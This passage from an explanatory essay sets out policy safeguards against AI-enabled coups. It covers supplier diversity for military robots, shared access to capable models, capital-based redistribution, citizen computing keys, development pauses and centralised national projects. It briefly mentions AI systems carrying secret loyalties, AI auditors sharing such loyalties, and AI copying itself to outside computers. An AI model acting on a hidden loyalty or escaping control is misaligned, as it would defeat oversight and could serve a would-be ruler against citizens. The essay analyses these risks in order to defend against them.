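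Armies could protect themselves further by buying from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of selling secretly disloyal machines. An army with one supplier has a 5% chance of being entirely disloyal. With three equal suppliers, the chance that at least two are disloyal is 0.7%, but the chance that at least one is disloyal is 14%. Three suppliers are therefore safer than one if the loyal machines would stop a coup, but more dangerous if a third of the army could carry it out while the rest did nothing. Forethought also recommends a hard-wired off switch, and warns that having several manufacturers offers little protection if they all use one developer's AI to design their machines.

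The companies that signed the White House accord promised to appoint outside auditors, but no American law requires anyone to check AI systems for secret loyalties. The Pentagon buys AI from several developers, but its exclusion of Anthropic shows that a leader who wanted obedient AI could drop suppliers. Legislators could make this harder by requiring the military to use several suppliers as a condition of funding.

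### Keeping others informed and equally equipped

A president who planned to weaken the courts would have a harder time if his opponents had legal advice as good as his own. Forethought therefore wants developers to share their best AI, but to choose who gets access based on what it can do.

| What the AI is good at | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Political strategy | The public if possible, and otherwise auditors, company staff and all political parties |
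| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Weapons research | Few users, under the supervision of several government bodies |

Developers would also tell legislators from all major parties what their most capable models can do, including unreleased ones, and who is using large amounts of computing power. Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert outsiders when someone asks them for help with a coup.

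California and the European Union already require some disclosure, and Anthropic shared Mythos early with companies it chose. But neither California nor the EU requires developers to give opposition parties the same AI as the government.

An official can defeat a disclosure rule by declaring a project secret. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, asked about a huge plant being built in Washington State. The secretary of war told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry. The plant was going to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Truman learned the full story only after he became president. A law that gave named members of each party a right to inspect such projects would make it harder to avoid disclosure this way, provided those members had staff who understood what they were inspecting.

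Competition policy could keep several developers in business. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app. The ruling came almost five years after the government brought the case, a long time in AI. A president could also tell prosecutors to drop such a case. Forethought would go further and discourage AI companies from designing their own chips, so that no single company controls every stage of production. That could reduce competition in chips, because Google's are among the few alternatives to Nvidia's.

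### Giving people a share of the income

If wages disappeared, governments could tax the owners of machines or give everyone a share in the machines. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare these options in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect AI software to multiply faster than the chips and robots it runs on, so the owners of that hardware would eventually receive nearly all income. They argue that under full automation, a policy could reduce inequality only by spreading ownership of the hardware or the income from it.

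A government could do this by giving everyone capital, or by paying a basic income that it funds from capital taxes and raises in line with capital income. The increases matter because a fixed payment worth a fifth of average income today would be worth only 2% of it once average income had grown tenfold.

Growiec and colleagues also show why some countries would have little to share. In their model, profits that go to foreign owners affect a country's people in the same way as profits that independent AI systems keep. A country without AI companies or data centres could tax neither. This supports Trammell and Patel's case for a global tax, although governments are far from agreeing on one. Dozens of countries have introduced a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals since 2024, but in January 2026, under American pressure, they agreed to exempt groups based in the United States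 from its main cross-border rules.

The United States has made a small start on giving people capital. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the $1,000 grew 7% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18. That would be useful but could not replace wages, and a later Congress can decline to extend the programme.

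### A computing allotment for every citizen

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that a government that hands out money can later withhold it. They suggest also giving each citizen a digital key to some of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate or lease out this computing power, so people could exert pressure by refusing to, as workers do by striking.

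Suppose a country has 10 million AI chips and 40 million adults, and a law gives citizens control of 40% of the chips. Each adult then controls a tenth of a chip. If a chip rents for £20,000 a year, each adult earns £2,000 a year. If the government cancels an election and 60% of adults refuse to lease their share, 24% of the country's computing power shuts down.

If citizens withheld their computing power, AI-run businesses would lose customers and the government would lose tax revenue, so the government might well make concessions. But if the army, police, tax office and power grid needed only 30% of the country's computing power, the government could keep them running and let everyone else go short. In general, if citizens control a share *a* of all computing power and a fraction *w* of them withhold it, the share left is 1 − *aw*. The government can't keep its essential services running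 if this is less than the share they need.

| Share that citizens control | Citizens who withhold | Computing power left | Can the government run its essential services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 76% | Yes |
| 40% | 100% | 60% | Yes |
| 80% | 60% | 52% | Yes |
| 80% | 90% | 28% | No |

A 40% allotment could therefore cost a government money but not shut it down. Even with an 80% allotment, a shutdown would require nearly everyone to join the refusal. The refusal would also become harder to sustain as it spread, because rents would rise and each person would gain more by giving it up. Losing £167 a month would be manageable for someone with other income, but not for someone who lived on the rent.

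The government could also prepare for withholding by building chips outside the scheme. Doubling the total this way would cut the citizens' share from 40% to 20%. More efficient software would reduce the computing power its essential services need. If most citizens had signed five-year leases with a few large brokers, the brokers would have most of the bargaining power. Withholding would hurt the government most if chips were scarce, citizens controlled most of them, leases were short and people had savings.

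The scheme also depends on a lock that chip makers would have to build into the hardware. A government with excellent hackers might break the lock, or it might force the manufacturer to create a master key. It could also cancel every key by emergency decree, though that would give all citizens a clear reason to resist together. A ruler could avoid this by disabling only his opponents' keys, so the system would need to work without revealing who owned which key. No country has tried such a scheme.

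### Slowing or stopping development

Slowing AI development would help preserve many existing checks, because governments, armies and employers would need people for longer. It would also give legislators time to set up other safeguards. Governments could slow development by, for example, limiting how much computing power developers use for training and sending inspectors to data centres.

In March 2023 an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they carried on. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, but the company itself decided when to stop and resume. No government has ordered a general halt.

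Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary pauses can't end the race, because governments see AI as a route to military power. They expect what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival countries restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one country seemed close to dominating its rivals, the rivals could disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading powers already deter each other this way, because AI projects are so easy to sabotage.

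Threats of attack between countries might stop one country from dominating the rest, but they would do little to protect citizens from their own governments. A foreign government might not care whether its rival's robots obeyed a parliament or a dictator. The threat of attack would also give a president good reasons to demand secrecy and emergency powers.

Enforcing a binding halt to AI development would require inspectors to know where advanced chips were and what people were doing with them. Whoever directed the inspectors could decide who was allowed to build AI, so a government could stop its domestic rivals while continuing its own work in secret. Inspectors from several countries would make this harder, but any major power could expel them.

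### One guarded project or many

A similar problem arises when governments consider merging the leading AI companies into one national project. Forethought accepts that a merger could reduce other dangers. A single project wouldn't have to race domestic competitors, so it could spend more on safety. It could also do more to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and AI systems from copying themselves to outside computers.

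Wide access makes these dangers worse. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't take the model back, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. If the model could give expert advice on viruses, a terrorist might use it to make a biological weapon. If each group with such a model had a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1% a year with ten groups and nearly 100% with 10,000.

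But a single project would give a plotter one organisation to capture. People outside the project might not know enough to detect a secret loyalty in its AI, and its own AI auditors might share that loyalty. The army would have only one supplier of AI. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to let anyone else use its best models. If AI were widely available, a newspaper or an opposition party could run its own model, which no executive or minister could switch off.

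Much of this conflict goes away once the type of AI is clear. Few people should have a model that can design a virus, because it is as dangerous as the most reckless person who has it. A model that gives political advice should be widely available, since it is most dangerous when only one side has it. Models that can hack or do AI research are harder to deal with, because restricting them protects people from criminals but strengthens whoever keeps access. Forethought proposes giving more people access in stages and having several groups monitor what they do. Hendrycks and colleagues also seek a middle course, in which several responsible countries have the most dangerous models but the public and rogue states do not.

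If a government centralised development anyway, Forethought proposes that legislators, courts and preferably allied countries oversee the project, and that several companies be allowed to sell access to its models. It mentions a precedent for sharing control, the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone without each other's consent and set up a joint committee that included Canada. By 1946 the United States had the bomb and no longer needed British scientists. Congress then banned the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, and many of its members didn't know the agreement existed.

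### Why the order of events matters

Britain lost its share of control once it had little left to offer. Citizens could be in the same position if they wait until machines have replaced them before asking for safeguards. Companies, governments and armies still need people, and no leader can be sure of ending up in charge. Forethought argues that even powerful people therefore have a reason to support limits on everyone. It wants the safeguards in place by the time AI can give real help to someone planning a coup.

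The earlier game between a ruler and two groups shows how little warning people might get. The ruler gained by taking property once a joint challenge had less than a 44% chance of success. Suppose that chance is 80% today and falls by 15 percentage points a year. After two years it would be 50%, so the ruler would still leave property alone, but after three it would be 35%. A safeguard that took three years to set up would come too late, even though nothing had visibly gone wrong while it was being built.

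Acting early also has risks. Forethought admits it doesn't know which rules would work best, and that overcautious ones could make AI much less productive, which would give leaders a good excuse to remove them. 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans could backfire, and advises most people to keep the problem in mind for now instead of working on it directly. These concerns better justify starting with simpler measures, such as disclosure and whistleblower protection, than waiting. The more demanding measures take longest to build, so engineers would have to start testing them well before anyone knew whether they were needed.

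Early safeguards would also have to last. Taxes and disclosure rules work only while officials enforce them, but a robot that refuses illegal orders, or a chip that needs a citizen's key, would keep working until someone altered it. A ruler with enough engineers or AI might be able to alter them, but Forethought expects many would-be rulers to be opportunists who act only if they get an easy chance. A president who first had to dismiss the auditors, replace the suppliers and retrain the army's robots might never try, and if he did, others would have time to notice while they could still stop him.
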